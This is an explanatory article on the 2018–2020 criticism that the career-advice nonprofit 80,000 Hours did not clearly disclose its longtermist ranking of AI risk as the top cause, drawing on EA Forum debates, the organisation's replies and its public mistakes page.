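# 80,000 Hours and the criticism that it did not clearly disclose its longtermist and AI focus

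## 80,000 Hours, its priorities and two meanings of "cause-neutral"

80,000 Hours is a London nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do a lot of good. Its name is a rough count of the hours in a working life. It is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. Since 2016 it has ranked risks from artificial intelligence above every other problem. Between about 2018 and 2020, critics argued that newcomers could easily miss this ranking, and that the advice steered people towards AI when they had come for general guidance. Most of this criticism appeared on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. 80,000 Hours accepted part of the complaint and disputed part of it, and in 2025 it openly made AI its focus.

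### From a talk to a website

In February 2011, Benjamin Todd, then a student, and the philosopher William MacAskill gave a talk in Oxford about which careers do the most good. 20 to 25 people came, and by Todd's count perhaps six of them changed careers. The talk led a small group including MacAskill to set up "High Impact Careers" that summer, which was renamed 80,000 Hours in the autumn. Todd, who led the organisation for about ten years, told this story in an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2022. The nonprofit went through the start-up programme Y Combinator in summer 2015, and its profile on Y Combinator's site, *80,000 Hours*, lists Todd and MacAskill as the founders.

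People remembered the talk for its case for earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. Newspaper and radio journalists liked the idea, and for years many people thought it was all 80,000 Hours stood for. The organisation included this among its errors on *Our mistakes*, the public page where it listed them until early 2023. So the staff already knew, before anyone complained about AI, how much their public image could differ from their views.

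The interest in AI also dated from the early years. Todd recalled that 80,000 Hours was started partly so that one organisation could talk prominently about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-run prospects. Its older sister organisation, Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to charity, would keep such risks in the background. Todd was speaking a decade later, but his account fits that of his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, a colleague since 2012, who remembered heated office arguments about longtermism in those years.

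At first 80,000 Hours offered articles and one-on-one advice. It dropped the advice in 2015 to concentrate on the website, and traffic grew from about 100,000 a year in 2014 to about 1.5 million in 2017. It later brought advising back and added a podcast, a job board and a headhunting service. Far more people read the site than spoke to an adviser. In April 2020 Todd wrote on the EA Forum, on behalf of 80,000 Hours, that the team expected to advise 200 to 300 people that year and could speak to only about a fifth of applicants.

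That is why the wording on the site matters. In the same post, Todd reported, citing a then-unpublished survey of the movement, that 80,000 Hours had become the biggest way people found out about EA and got involved in it. In 2022 Todd made a slightly more modest claim, saying that word of mouth often came first. One critic in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous contributors answer* (2020), a collection of outside opinions on its flaws, thought that it had "kind of cornered the market" on career advice for EA and worried that people took the advice as gospel.

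### How longtermism leads to AI

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. It leads to a ranking with AI above global health by a short chain of steps:

1. A person's welfare counts equally whenever that person lives. Michelle Hutchinson of 80,000 Hours, replying to a comment on Todd's post, felt "fairly sure" of this, and much less sure how best to help.
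2. If humanity survives, the people of the future may vastly outnumber those alive today.
3. Preventing extinction, or lasting damage to civilisation, could therefore do more good than even very large benefits to the present generation.
4. Among such threats, AI looks both large and neglected, so one more person working on it can make an unusual difference.

Counting future people can change which career saves more lives in expectation, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a career in AI safety, which is work to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, it saves 8,000 of the roughly eight billion people alive now in expectation. A career in global health that saves 10,000 lives does more good by that count. If a trillion future people are also counted, the AI safety career saves about a million lives in expectation,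 about a hundred times as many as the global health career.

People reject this argument at different steps. Some doubt that it is a loss if future people never exist, which would remove the trillion from the calculation. Others accept the trillion but doubt that anyone can know that a given career shifts the odds, even by one in a million. A reader can also prioritize AI without being a longtermist. If the same career cut the risk by one in 100,000, it would save 80,000 of the people alive now, which is still more than the global health career would save. Whether an adviser is a longtermist and how highly they rank AI are therefore separate questions, and a reader deciding how far to trust the advice could reasonably want to know both.

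80,000 Hours stated its longtermist view in places. In an undated description of its work, it wrote that the most pressing problems were those that threaten human extinction or could make the long-run future worse, and that it spent most of its time on them. It added that it was not sure it was right, and that many other important issues affected only the near future. This passage discloses longtermism plainly enough, but it does not mention AI, and newcomers may not have come across it.

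### The guide that newcomers read

In its 2025 strategy post, 80,000 Hours wrote that it had ranked risks from AI as the top problem "since 2016". In 2016 it also launched the career guide that became its best-known work.

The guide looked like a method for choosing a career. Clearer Thinking's launch notice, *80,000 Hours* (June 2016), listed questions the guide would answer: what makes for a dream job, how to get a job, which jobs help people the most, and which lead to long-term success. None of them mentions a cause. The book version, 80,000 Hours (2017), opens with a chapter on dream jobs that covers overrated goals and whether to follow your passion. The team chose this framing deliberately. Wiblin remembered those articles as written for "a reasonably broad audience", and Todd explained that the team wanted to rank well on Google for phrases such as "careers that make a difference".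 In 2022 the site was still drawing new readers from those searches.

Choosing a cause was part of the method, since the launch notice also listed the question of how to find the world's most pressing problems. But readers who came to the guide through its opening chapter or its publicity would have seen the choice of cause presented as a question, although the staff already had an answer. One forum commenter later remembered the guide as a "cause-neutral way to think systematically about their career", and thought that by 2018 the goal had become recruitment.

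The sources differ slightly on when the guide was replaced. Announcing a new edition in 2023, 80,000 Hours wrote that the guide had contained its core content from 2016 to 2019, but its request for feedback that May dated the change to 2018. The 2018 review on the mistakes page reconciles the two dates. Staff spent that year writing a "key ideas" series to replace the guide, and realised only in the autumn that a summary of the series could replace it straight away. That summary became the key ideas page, a long article that was the new main statement of the advice. For about three years, then, AI was the top-ranked priority while a general guide was the main introduction for readers. At the time, 80,000 Hours said it was replacing the guide because the writing was at the wrong level for the talented graduates it most wanted to reach, a reason unrelated to disclosure. Todd added in 2020 that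 the team had also wanted to be more upfront about its views.

### Neutral in method, or balanced in coverage

People who had put AI first published a guide that readers took to be cause-neutral. Whether this was misleading depends on what "cause-neutral" means. Stefan Schubert, writing for the Centre for Effective Altruism in March 2017, found that the movement used the term for at least four ideas, and two of them matter here.

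An adviser is cause-neutral in method if they choose causes only by how much good is likely to come from working on them. Balanced coverage means giving several causes a fair hearing and equal service, whatever the adviser's own ranking. An adviser might compare malaria, factory farming, pandemics and AI without favouritism, conclude that AI is the most pressing, and from then on write mostly about AI. This adviser is neutral in method but does not provide balanced coverage. A university careers office that gives every cause one leaflet without comparing any of them provides balanced coverage but is not cause-neutral in method.

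In *Understanding cause neutrality*, a talk from the same year, Schubert argued that choosing causes impartially is compatible with the whole movement working on a single one. According to the 2017 paper, impartial people should converge on a few causes if those do vastly more good than the rest, and a small organisation can seldom develop expertise in more than one field. Uncertainty about the ranking is a reason to work on more causes, and so are diminishing returns, especially for large actors. 80,000 Hours had about 14 staff in 2020, which favours specialising, but it influenced the careers of many readers, and the case for working on a range of causes is stronger for those readers as a group.

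In April 2016 Hutchinson, then writing for Giving What We Can, called that organisation "fundamentally cause neutral" although its website and presentations typically talked about global poverty. This was the same defence, applied to public material that leaned towards near-term causes, so the distinction was not invented to defend AI.

The term "cause-impartial" has since been used in two senses. Schubert uses "cause-impartiality" to mean neutrality in method. The critic who opened the discussion under Todd's 2020 post used "cause-impartial" for communities and events that welcome people of every cause, which is close to balanced coverage, and faulted 80,000 Hours for not being cause-impartial in this sense. In 2025 the organisation described its own goal as "cause-impartial" in the same post that narrowed its work to AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly the full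 range of human intellectual work). Both uses are coherent, but a reader who knows only one may think that people using the other are being evasive.

Insiders also saw the service as general. Schubert's paper gives 80,000 Hours' coaching as an example of an institution "for allocating resources across causes", and the Centre for Effective Altruism was then 80,000 Hours' parent organisation. The paper is about terminology and mentions the coaching only in passing, and coaching that moves most people into one cause would still fit that description. But if the parent organisation described the coaching this way a year after AI reached the top of the list, it is understandable that newcomers expected it to cover a range of causes.

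### Pages that no longer matched the staff's views

Part of the gap between what the site said and what staff believed came from old pages that nobody had updated. The best-documented case concerns career capital, the skills, connections and credentials that improve a person's later options. The 2016 guide urged readers to build it early and stressed flexible career capital, which is useful in many fields. By December 2017, 80,000 Hours had noticed that some of its engaged readers were heading for consulting, software engineering and tech start-ups as a result. The staff thought these were rarely the best early choices for someone focused on the top problems. They now believed that most such people should go straight into a priority path, one of the short list of careers that 80,000 Hours recommended most strongly, or perhaps to graduate school.

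This advice depends on the ranking of causes. Flexible skills make sense for people who do not yet know which problem to work on, but specialised skills are usually more useful for those who have settled on AI or pandemics. 80,000 Hours gave much the same explanation. The old article therefore reflected the outlook of an adviser still undecided between causes, although 80,000 Hours' advisers had largely made up their minds.

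80,000 Hours planned to publish a clarification in January 2018 and rewrite the article later that year, but did neither. In its review at the end of 2018, it reported that two major drafts were unpublished and that the old article still misrepresented the staff's views, as a critic on the EA Forum had rightly pointed out. The staff only then added a note at the top, which they thought they should have done a year earlier. The site had hundreds of old pages and the equivalent of two full-time people working on content, one of whom was busy with the podcast. The staff added a disclaimer to a 2015 career quiz that had also become outdated, and the quiz was gone by 2020. They also planned an automatic warning for old articles, which someone would have to switch off for each page that was still accurate.

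The staff shortage explains why nobody rewrote the article, but it is a weaker excuse for the missing note, which would have taken minutes. The organisation was also partly responsible for the shortage because it kept adding programmes during these years, a loss of focus that Todd later called an obvious mistake. Still, the omission looks much more like neglect than concealment. The staff had published their changed view in the annual review for 2017, though few people choosing a first job would think to look there. While some readers thought the organisation was broader than it was, an entry from November 2020 concerns engaged readers who thought it was more focused on AI than it was.

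### Three different charges

Critics often ran three complaints together, and each needs its own evidence.

One criticism is that the staff had a ranking of causes but did not disclose it where readers could easily find it. Testing this requires comparing what the staff believed in a given year with what a newcomer would have read that year. A few clear sentences in a prominent place would fix the problem, without requiring balanced coverage.

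80,000 Hours could be fully open about its focus and still be criticised as too narrow. In an April 2020 post, Todd set out how the organisation split its effort. At least half went to English speakers aged 20 to 35 who might enter a priority path, about 30% to other work on the priority problems or on possible future ones, and 20% to a wider range of roles and causes. The priority paths included no careers in global health or factory farming, and 80,000 Hours planned no new detailed articles on either. The post made the focus clear, but a reader who cared most about near-term causes, those valued mainly for their effects on people and animals alive now or soon, could still object to it. One of the anonymous contributors of 2020 asked for more support for people not primarily focused on the long-term future. Whether that objection succeeds depends on the four steps above and on what a small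 team can do well.

The last complaint is that newcomers may mistake 80,000 Hours' view of longtermism for that of effective altruism as a whole, because more people enter the movement through it than through any other organisation. Members of the movement disagree about longtermism, and many put global health or animals first. The complaint depends more on 80,000 Hours' popularity than on what it wrote about itself, since its key ideas page would do little harm if it were one of ten equally popular introductions. Todd conceded much of this in 2020, writing that the page was not the ideal introduction to EA for everyone and that other groups should write their own.

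## The complaints of 2018 to 2020 and the replies

The best-known complaint about 80,000 Hours is that it drew people in with general advice and then steered them towards AI. Very little written in 2018 makes that complaint directly. The closest are two EA Forum posts from that year, one about how the whole movement presented itself to the public and the other about who the career advice was for.

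### Early complaints about breadth

In August 2018 Joey Savoie argued, in *Problems with EA representativeness and how to solve it*, that material presented as typical of EA focused much more on the far future than its members did. Savoie counted 11.5 hours of talks on existential risk at that year's EA Global, the movement's main conference, compared with 4.5 on animal welfare and 3 on global poverty. Savoie mentioned 80,000 Hours only in passing, to say that its career talks were nominally about any cause but in effect about existential risk. The conference's curator sorted the talks differently and put AI and other catastrophic risks at 25%, animals at 21% and global health at 14%.

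Savoie was more tolerant of organisations that openly favoured one cause. One proposed remedy was for anything branded as representative of EA to give at least 20% of its space to each of three main cause areas. The rule would probably not have applied to 80,000 Hours' site, even if many people first encountered EA there, because 80,000 Hours published under its own name. Vaughan and Hesketh-Rowe, writing for the Centre for Effective Altruism, acknowledged the concern and planned a separate post about it.

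On 21 November 2018 a forum user called lexande published *Towards better EA career advice*, the most direct criticism of 80,000 Hours from that year. The post does not mention AI or longtermism. lexande found the site vague about what it takes to get particular jobs and wanted more on backup plans for the many readers who would not get the most competitive ones. lexande also wrote that pages contradicted one another and rarely stated whom they were for, and that friends had come away demoralised. The post advised members to be more cautious about recommending 80,000 Hours to newcomers as a source of general career advice. lexande explained in the comments that articles urging local EA groups to send new members to the site had prompted the post.

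80,000 Hours replied that there were "two visions" for the organisation: giving broad career advice to a large share of graduates, or finding people for a smaller number of hard-to-fill roles in the problems it thought most pressing. It had chosen the second, and its focus had been narrowing for several years. It admitted that it had not yet made this clear to the community, partly because a redraft of the front page and career guide was causing delays. It had also heard the opposite complaint from people well placed for the priority paths, who found the advice too simplistic and stopped reading. In its review of 2018, 80,000 Hours said that one of its problems was not focusing enough on the potential applicants it ranked highest.

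lexande answered that a narrow focus was entirely reasonable, and hoped only that people would think twice before recommending the site for broader purposes. So by late 2018 the critic and the organisation agreed that the focus had narrowed and that many people had not noticed. Some of those people were doing the recommending. A commenter called Jamie sent anyone who wanted career advice to 80,000 Hours by default, since no other EA organisation specialised in it. Another commenter used the site as a gentle introduction to EA because it offered practical advice and did not start by asking people to give money away. The admission itself sat in a comment thread on the movement's own forum, where someone arriving from a search engine would not have seen it.

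A few months later, Koehler (2019), in *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours' research that might help with job-search frustrations*, described another way the site could mislead. Arden Koehler, then a contractor about to join the staff, was writing in a personal capacity. The team knew EA organisations best, so jobs there were more likely to appear on the site than jobs elsewhere, even when the unfamiliar jobs might do more good. Readers would have found it hard to tell whether the staff had ranked a missing career low or had never looked at it.

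In the discussion that followed, lexande repeated that each page should state its intended audience, and argued that 80,000 Hours had a responsibility to people who trusted it with their most important decisions. An English undergraduate called Joy liked the career guide and found it useful, but thought it "a little bizarre" to read pages carrying a notice that they were misleading. The staff had begun adding notes to old pages, but this evidently solved only part of the problem.

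The clearest account of 2018 as a turning point towards AI is a 2020 comment on Todd (2020), *What will 80,000 Hours provide (and not provide)*. A user called Khorton, who remembered the original career guide as cause-neutral, wrote that by 2018 the goal had seemed to be "to recruit readers to work in AI and ops" (operations, the administrative and managerial work of running an organisation). Khorton did not know whether 80,000 Hours had changed its goals or only how it communicated them. This is one person's memory, but it fits what the organisation had told lexande about its narrowing focus.

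### EarlyVelcro and the nine priority paths

On 2 November 2019 a user called EarlyVelcro asked on the forum whether 80,000 Hours focused too much on AI risk. By then the home page prominently featured the key ideas page, and EarlyVelcro had easily found the ranking of causes there but objected to it. As EarlyVelcro read it, the page dismissed climate change and nuclear war as less neglected, placed biological risks below AI, and briefly mentioned global poverty and animal welfare as areas for people who did not want to focus on long-term effects. EarlyVelcro argued that helping people or animals now can also shape the distant future, for instance by spreading better values.

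EarlyVelcro also doubted the case for focusing on AI, arguing that advanced AI might be many decades away, that nobody had a clear idea which safety work was useful, and that more than 99.9% of people could not do productive research in the field. The doubt about timing looks much weaker now than it did in 2019. EarlyVelcro also cited safety researchers who expected AI to turn out safe by default. One of them replied that a 90% chance of safety still left a 10% chance of catastrophe, which was worth reducing.

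Todd thought the post misrepresented the page. He wrote that only two of the nine priority paths were directly about AI safety, and that the page also recommended other options and discussed how personal fit could lead someone to a different problem. EarlyVelcro found the count "slightly disingenuous" because several of the other seven paths could be read as helping AI safety indirectly, but accepted that Todd had not meant it that way.

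Howie Lempel, also of 80,000 Hours, conceded part of this. He said that the page did not recommend that everyone in EA work on AI, and that the staff did not want anything close to that. But he could see how it might give the impression that AI dominated the recommendations, since most of the other paths and problems it discussed were "meta" or "capacity building", meaning they strengthened the movement or its knowledge rather than tackling a particular problem. He added that the organisation's content had been particularly heavy on AI over the previous year, and that he expected AI to take up a smaller share over the next few years.

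Lempel's remark about content is more informative than the dispute over the count, because what the staff published shows their emphasis better than the names of the paths do. Someone who takes a job building the EA movement, for example, may end up sending recruits to AI safety or to malaria prevention. Lempel also promised a fuller list of other promising areas. 80,000 Hours kept that promise in June 2020, when Koehler posted two lists on the forum, one of problems beyond its current priorities and one of careers beyond its priority paths. EarlyVelcro's post is evidence that some readers found the recommendations too narrow, but it is poor evidence of concealment, because EarlyVelcro had learned of the focus from the organisation's own main page.

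### What the April 2020 post disclosed

Todd published the post on 17 April 2020 to tell the movement what 80,000 Hours would and would not do, so that other groups could fill the gaps. 80,000 Hours planned to devote at least half of its effort to people suited to its priority paths, meaning those with a chance of roughly 5% or more of succeeding in one. The balance between causes varied considerably by programme.

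| Programme | Plans for causes outside the priority problems |
|---|---|
| Articles | No new detailed articles on global health or animal welfare, though general career advice would continue |
| Podcast | About 20% of episodes on a wider range of problems |
| Job board | About 20% of staff time; in May 2020 the board listed 110 global health jobs and 50 in factory farming |
| One-on-one advice | Very little, since almost everyone advised would be suited to a priority path or something close to it |
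| Headhunting | None for some time |

The remaining variety was mostly in the podcast and the job board, which anyone could use, while personal help went almost entirely to the priority problems. A visitor who saw 50 factory farming jobs on the board could reasonably have assumed that an adviser would help with a career in factory farming. The post corrected that assumption for anyone who read it, but did not say how much of the effort went to AI, one of seven priority problems on Todd's list. Todd added that the allocation matched the views of EA Forum members and other committed people in the movement, but the people who felt misled were mostly newcomers.

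Several readers praised the post for its openness. Denise Melchin said it was extremely useful to have the organisation's role explained in one place. Even the post's sharpest critic, a former community organiser called weeatquince, returned in December 2021 to recommend it as a model for other EA organisations.

### Lost trust and Todd's regret

On 21 April 2020 weeatquince wrote that the post was disappointing because 80,000 Hours had become so focused on the long-term future. weeatquince described four things seen while organising EA groups a few years earlier:

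- Someone had stopped engaging with EA because it now seemed to be all about the long-term future, and pointed to 80,000 Hours as the evidence.
- Someone else wanted career coaching and had "pretended to be super interested in AI" to get it.
- weeatquince's own coach at 80,000 Hours had seemed to have a hidden agenda to push AI over other options.
- People worried about a bait and switch, in which EA invited them to work out how to do good when the organisers had already settled on the answer.

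These are anecdotes, and weeatquince later softened some of them. The coaching might have been an odd case, because weeatquince knew the staff personally. But the second story shows that an undisclosed preference can also mislead advisers. If applicants guess that interest in AI will get them a place and exaggerate their own, advisers will think more people share their priorities than really do.

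Michelle Hutchinson, who worked on the advising, apologised for the bad experience and said that 80,000 Hours had been too prescriptive in the past about what people should do. She also suggested that some of the apparent pressure came from differences in what advisers knew. An adviser who knows a lot about pandemics and little about cybersecurity will have more to say about pandemics, and the person being advised may mistake this for pressure to work on them.

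Todd replied on 23 April that he sympathised with people who had experienced a bait and switch on entering EA, and gave this as one reason for the more upfront key ideas page. He rejected covering more causes as a remedy because it would move effort to areas the staff thought far less valuable, and his small team already had only 2.3 people for each priority area. He also argued that promoting causes that the staff did not consider top priorities would itself create a bait and switch, because readers would infer the staff's values from what they promoted. He preferred advice on careers in global poverty or animal welfare to come from people who prioritise that cause.

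weeatquince was not persuaded. Most local organisers had a favourite cause and still ran impartial groups, and civil servants with political opinions advised ministers of any party. 80,000 Hours could do the same by keeping its own ranking separate from its advice. As things stood, weeatquince thought, it had broken some of the trust that should exist between it and its readers.

The comparison with civil servants fits only part of what 80,000 Hours did. Civil servants usually advise ministers on how to achieve aims the ministers already have, but many readers of a career guide want help choosing their aims. weeatquince's coaching method was closer to the civil servant's. It included asking people how much they cared about one human, 100 pigs or humans in 100 years, and building a plan from their answers. Hutchinson preferred to talk mostly to people who already shared her view of whose welfare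 counts, because she found those conversations the most productive. Both methods seem defensible, but hers depends on applicants knowing her view in advance.

Todd made his fullest concession on 27 April, when he agreed that 80,000 Hours had sometimes portrayed itself as "a more general source of EA careers advice than we were". He said he regretted it if this had disappointed people or slowed the creation of alternatives. But he did not accept that putting some causes first had betrayed anyone. He wrote that the organisation had a duty to be clear about its priorities, both to its readers and, even more, to the people those readers might help. He added that it had been clearer in recent years, but that the older impression had been hard to change.

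weeatquince then withdrew the claim that 80,000 Hours had clearly been doing something wrong, calling it perhaps too harsh, and agreed with Todd that their main difference was over how to weigh breadth against expected impact. It was still unclear to weeatquince whether the organisation had changed its strategy or only its messaging.

### The argument about disclosure

The same day, a commenter called MichaelStJules looked at the front page. It told visitors that they had 80,000 hours in their careers, asked how they could best use them to help solve the world's most pressing problems, and offered free advice and support. It did not mention longtermism. MichaelStJules thought that this was probably the commitment most responsible for the feeling of a bait and switch, and one that many visitors would disagree with. Nobody in the thread laid the argument out formally, but it needs four premises:

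1. Readers come to 80,000 Hours expecting general career advice.
2. The advice rests on a contested moral premise.
3. Readers cannot allow for a premise that nobody has told them about.
4. The front page did not tell them.

If all four hold, some readers relied on the advice without being able to judge whether it suited their own values.

The first premise is well supported. Group organisers and ordinary members sent people to the site for general advice, and 80,000 Hours acknowledged the mismatch in 2018 and 2020.

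The second holds for the choice of cause. A commenter under EarlyVelcro's post quoted a calculation from the key ideas page. It started from a 5% chance that civilisation lasts ten million years, which gives an expected 5,000 future generations, and a 55% chance that thousands of people working together would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Multiplying these gives about 28 generations saved, or 280 billion lives at ten billion people per generation. As the commenter noted, nearly all of those "saved" are people who would otherwise never be born, so readers who do not count that as saving a life will reject the total. But the site also had plenty of advice that does not depend on this premise, such as how to make a backup plan.

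Todd replied that ranking causes is part of being honest with readers, which bears on the third premise. A reader who sees AI ranked above global health already knows a good deal and can go elsewhere. Sadoff, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, criticised 80,000 Hours for this ranking, which it had published in 2018. But a reader cannot tell from the ranking alone why AI comes first. The staff might know something about AI that the reader does not, which would be a reason to defer to them. Or they might give more weight to people not yet born, in which case a reader with different values has much less reason to defer. To know which, the reader also needs to see the moral premise.

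MichaelStJules was right about the front page, so the fourth premise is true, but whether it matters depends on the date. By November 2019 the home page directed people to an article that stated the longtermist case, with arithmetic, so a reader who followed the obvious link would have found it. A year earlier, as lexande pointed out, someone arriving at the front page might well have started with the career guide. The argument is therefore much stronger for the years of the guide than for spring 2020, when MichaelStJules made the observation. Even in 2020, though, people who went straight to the job board or only listened to the podcast could have missed the key ideas page.

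Todd's warning about promoting low-ranked causes is a good reply to people who wanted balanced coverage, but it does not answer this argument. The staff could have put a sentence about longtermism on the front page without promoting anything they did not believe.

A better objection to such a sentence, which MichaelStJules also raised, is that naming longtermism might turn away people whom the rest of the advice could help. Staff had described a similar problem to lexande in 2018, saying that mentioning the narrower options often led people to conclude that nothing on the site was suitable for them. Todd never gave this as a reason for leaving longtermism off the front page, and he did not reply to MichaelStJules's comment. If it had been the reason, it would have helped the critics, because readers who would leave on learning of a premise most need to know it. A sentence that named the focus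 and added that much of the advice applied to any cause might have kept some of them. Nobody in the thread had figures for how many readers it would have turned away, or for how many had already made plans without knowing about the premise.

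## What the mistakes page admits and what it leaves out

The people arguing about disclosure on the forum had no figures for what readers believed. 80,000 Hours had made one small attempt to find out in early 2020, which it later described on its mistakes page. The result was evidence against the critics' view, because the people it asked thought the organisation favoured AI more strongly than its staff said they did.

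80,000 Hours chose what went on the page and, in one version of the introduction, called it a selection of lessons that was "not exhaustive". A missing entry therefore does not mean that the organisation denied making a mistake. Many of the entries concern hiring, office searches and unmonitored web forms. A few, mostly from the 2019 and 2020 reviews, relate to what people thought the organisation was for.

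### December 2019: services and community culture

In the review dated December 2019, 80,000 Hours wrote that it should have done more to tell people which career services it did not intend to provide. Many people in EA were unsure whether it would advise undergraduates, or how much it would cover global health and factory farming. Some thought it would cover all EA career advice. Staff had drafted a post to clear this up but did not prioritise it enough. They published it in April 2020, almost 17 months after the organisation told lexande that it had not made its focus clear.

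The entry partly answers the complaint about disclosure, since 80,000 Hours concedes there that people did not know what it would do for them. But the entry covers services, not the ranking of causes. Someone could learn from it that 80,000 Hours had little to offer on factory farming without learning that its staff put AI first, or why. The only harm it mentions is that other groups might otherwise have filled the gaps sooner. It does not mention readers who had already planned a career on advice they took to be general.

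80,000 Hours also maintained that its annual reviews had been clear about its scope. They may have been, but donors sometimes saw those reviews well before anyone else. Todd (2021) explained in *80,000 Hours Annual Review* that a couple of the biggest donors received a private version of the 2020 review in November 2020, and the public version followed in May 2021.

A second entry from December 2019 concerns the culture of effective altruism. 80,000 Hours accepted that it had significantly affected that culture, partly because so many new people joined the community through it, and that it had not paid enough attention to these effects. It had concentrated on finding people for the hardest-to-fill roles and assumed that other organisations were better placed to guide the community. It had also worried that focusing on the community would make outsiders feel unwelcome. The staff later thought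 they might be among the best placed to help with some of the community's problems, and that their effects on its culture could matter more in the long run than the career changes they were counting.

This bears on the worry that newcomers mistake one organisation's view for the whole movement's. 80,000 Hours conceded the influence, which is half of the complaint, but did not say it had given newcomers a lopsided picture of EA's causes. It responded by giving "somewhat more" weight to culture when choosing projects. It also mentioned several ideas from a recent meeting of EA leaders, including more warmth, more balance between doing good and the rest of life, and more exploration of problems outside the movement's mainstream.

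Some outside advisers thought that part of the influence was harmful. 80,000 Hours put their concerns in an appendix to the 2019 review, so readers of the mistakes page learn that the concerns existed but not what they were. Other people's worries from the period are easier to find. In February 2020, 80,000 Hours published criticisms from anonymous contributors. One objected to public material that left many readers thinking they had nothing to offer, and thought it would be legitimate to stop addressing the public and recruit only elite candidates. The blog post *The career and the community* (2019) warned that the movement could draw people away from conventionally successful careers because it underrated how much good they could do in them. Both worries are about readers following advice that did not suit them, though neither is specifically about AI.

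The organisation named a different error as its most important of 2019. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had asked some of the people whose career changes 80,000 Hours counted among its biggest successes for more detail about what they would have done without it. Some gave 80,000 Hours a much smaller role than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated its effect on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. If so, 80,000 Hours had probably also steered fewer people into AI than its figures implied. That does not help anyone who relied on the advice, but it is a reason not to infer the scale of the harm from the organisation's claims of success.

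### The poll of early 2020

The main entry on AI comes from the November 2020 review. In it, 80,000 Hours wrote that from about 2017 to 2019 it had given the impression of focusing very heavily on AI "to the exclusion of other promising longtermist areas", and cited EarlyVelcro's post as one of many examples of how readers described it.

The evidence came from Brenton Mayer, a member of staff. Mayer informally asked several highly engaged members of the EA community how important they thought 80,000 Hours considered AI to be, compared with other longtermist priorities. Mayer then asked the staff for their actual views. The community members got two things wrong:

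- They thought 80,000 Hours valued careers in AI two to five times more highly, relative to other longtermist priorities, than it did.
- They expected it to want about twice as large a share of the EA community's labour to go into AI as it did.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the staff wanted 25% of the community's labour to go into AI. The people in the poll would have guessed that the staff wanted about 50%.

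The error about value could also send someone into the wrong job. If the staff thought a typical career in AI was worth 1.5 times as much as one in pandemic prevention, readers would have put the ratio between 3 and 7.5. A biologist who is twice as effective in pandemic prevention as in AI should choose pandemic prevention on the staff's figure, by 2 to 1.5, but AI on even the lowest of the readers' figures, by 3 to 2. Choosing AI would do less good by 80,000 Hours' own standards, which is presumably why the staff cared about the mistake.

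The poll is weak evidence. "Several" people answered, all of them highly engaged, and 80,000 Hours published only the ratios, without the questions or the staff's own numbers. The closest it came to giving those numbers was to say that its current views were reasonably close to the average response at the 2019 EA Leaders Forum, an invitation-only meeting. That is an odd benchmark for anyone worried about balance between causes. *Mistakes we've made*, the Centre for Effective Altruism's list of its own errors, says the forum had come to invite people disproportionately from groups with a longtermist outlook or a focus on global catastrophic risks. The Centre concluded that it should have stopped using the name "EA Leaders Forum" once the guests no longer represented the community's leaders.

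A larger limit is that Mayer compared AI only with other longtermist causes. The critics were typically concerned about newcomers who cared about global poverty and did not realise that the advice favoured the long-term future at all, and the poll did not include these people. In the invented example, staff wanted 25% of the community's labour in AI and engaged members guessed 50%, but a newcomer who had read only the career guide might have guessed 5%. Engaged members could therefore have overestimated 80,000 Hours' focus on AI while newcomers underestimated it. The poll supports the organisation's claim about its most engaged readers but does not address the complaint about newcomers.

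The engaged readers' guess was also a fair inference from the effort 80,000 Hours was putting into AI. In the page's review of 2018, 80,000 Hours wrote that it might have been inefficient to "invest so heavily" in content about AI policy before the pioneers of that career path had clearly defined it. It also recorded a problem with its personal advice on AI safety research. In early 2018, some leading people in the field told staff that researchers should be able to get into one of the top three or so machine learning PhD programmes in the world. This left some people it had advised in 2017 following older recommendations, most of them in graduate study in machine learning. The staff then settled, without much confidence, on a top-ten programme as the standard. Part of the gap that Mayer found may have been between the staff's stated views and how they were spending their time.

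### Why 80,000 Hours avoided a blunt correction

80,000 Hours tried to correct the impression by airing doubts about the movement's focus on AI, chiefly in a podcast interview with Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher. It also drew more attention to other options, through the longer lists of problems and careers that Koehler posted in 2020 and a post by Rob Wiblin urging people to consider a wider range of jobs. It noted that it had already been considering several of these steps before the poll.

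These were sensible remedies for the error in the poll. They did much less for disclosure, because a newcomer can't learn from a longer list of options which moral view produced the ranking. They partly address the charge of narrowness, though 80,000 Hours presented them as correcting how readers saw its priorities, not as changing those priorities.

The staff considered being more direct by publishing a post saying that most people in EA should not work on AI, but decided against it. They had written a similar post about earning to give, and readers took its message much further than the staff had intended. AI safety was still the organisation's top priority, so a second overreaction could have been harmful.

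The fear had some basis in experience. At a conference in San Francisco in August 2014, the staff found that many attendees saw them mainly as advocates of earning to give, even though these were supposedly the people who knew them best. Around the same time, they worried that readers had misapplied the idea of replaceability, which is that if one person turns down a job, somebody else will usually do it. Some readers may have refused good jobs at high-impact organisations as a result. Misunderstandings about career capital and "talent gaps" followed. By the end of 2017, the staff thought some misunderstanding was unavoidable when spreading complicated ideas to a mass audience.

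Still, 80,000 Hours had just asked its staff what share of the community's labour should go into AI, and it could have published the answer. "About a quarter", if that had been the figure, is harder to exaggerate than "most people should not", and it would have corrected both engaged readers and newcomers. Publishing numbers has its own risk. In 2018 the organisation had regretted relying on the results of its survey of hiring needs, and it told others not to rely on them either. But readers would have learned more from a rough figure with a warning than they did from a list of further options.

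### The note of July 2022

80,000 Hours later added a note above the AI entry. It wrote that its content no longer made the organisation seem more focused on AI than it was, and that as of July 2022 its recent content was "more likely to have underemphasised" how highly it ranked the problem. The staff thought other issues were important too, but that AI safety was probably the most pressing problem of the time.

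This is the closest the page comes to the critics' complaint, since the staff concede that readers of recent material could have underestimated the priority of AI. The concession is modest, though. The staff were judging their emphasis in material from around 2022, not the career guide or front page that people had complained about between 2018 and 2020. They cited no second poll, so the change from overstating to understating rests on their own impression. The note also appears under a heading about readers who thought the organisation was too focused on AI, so anyone skimming the table of contents would reach the opposite conclusion.

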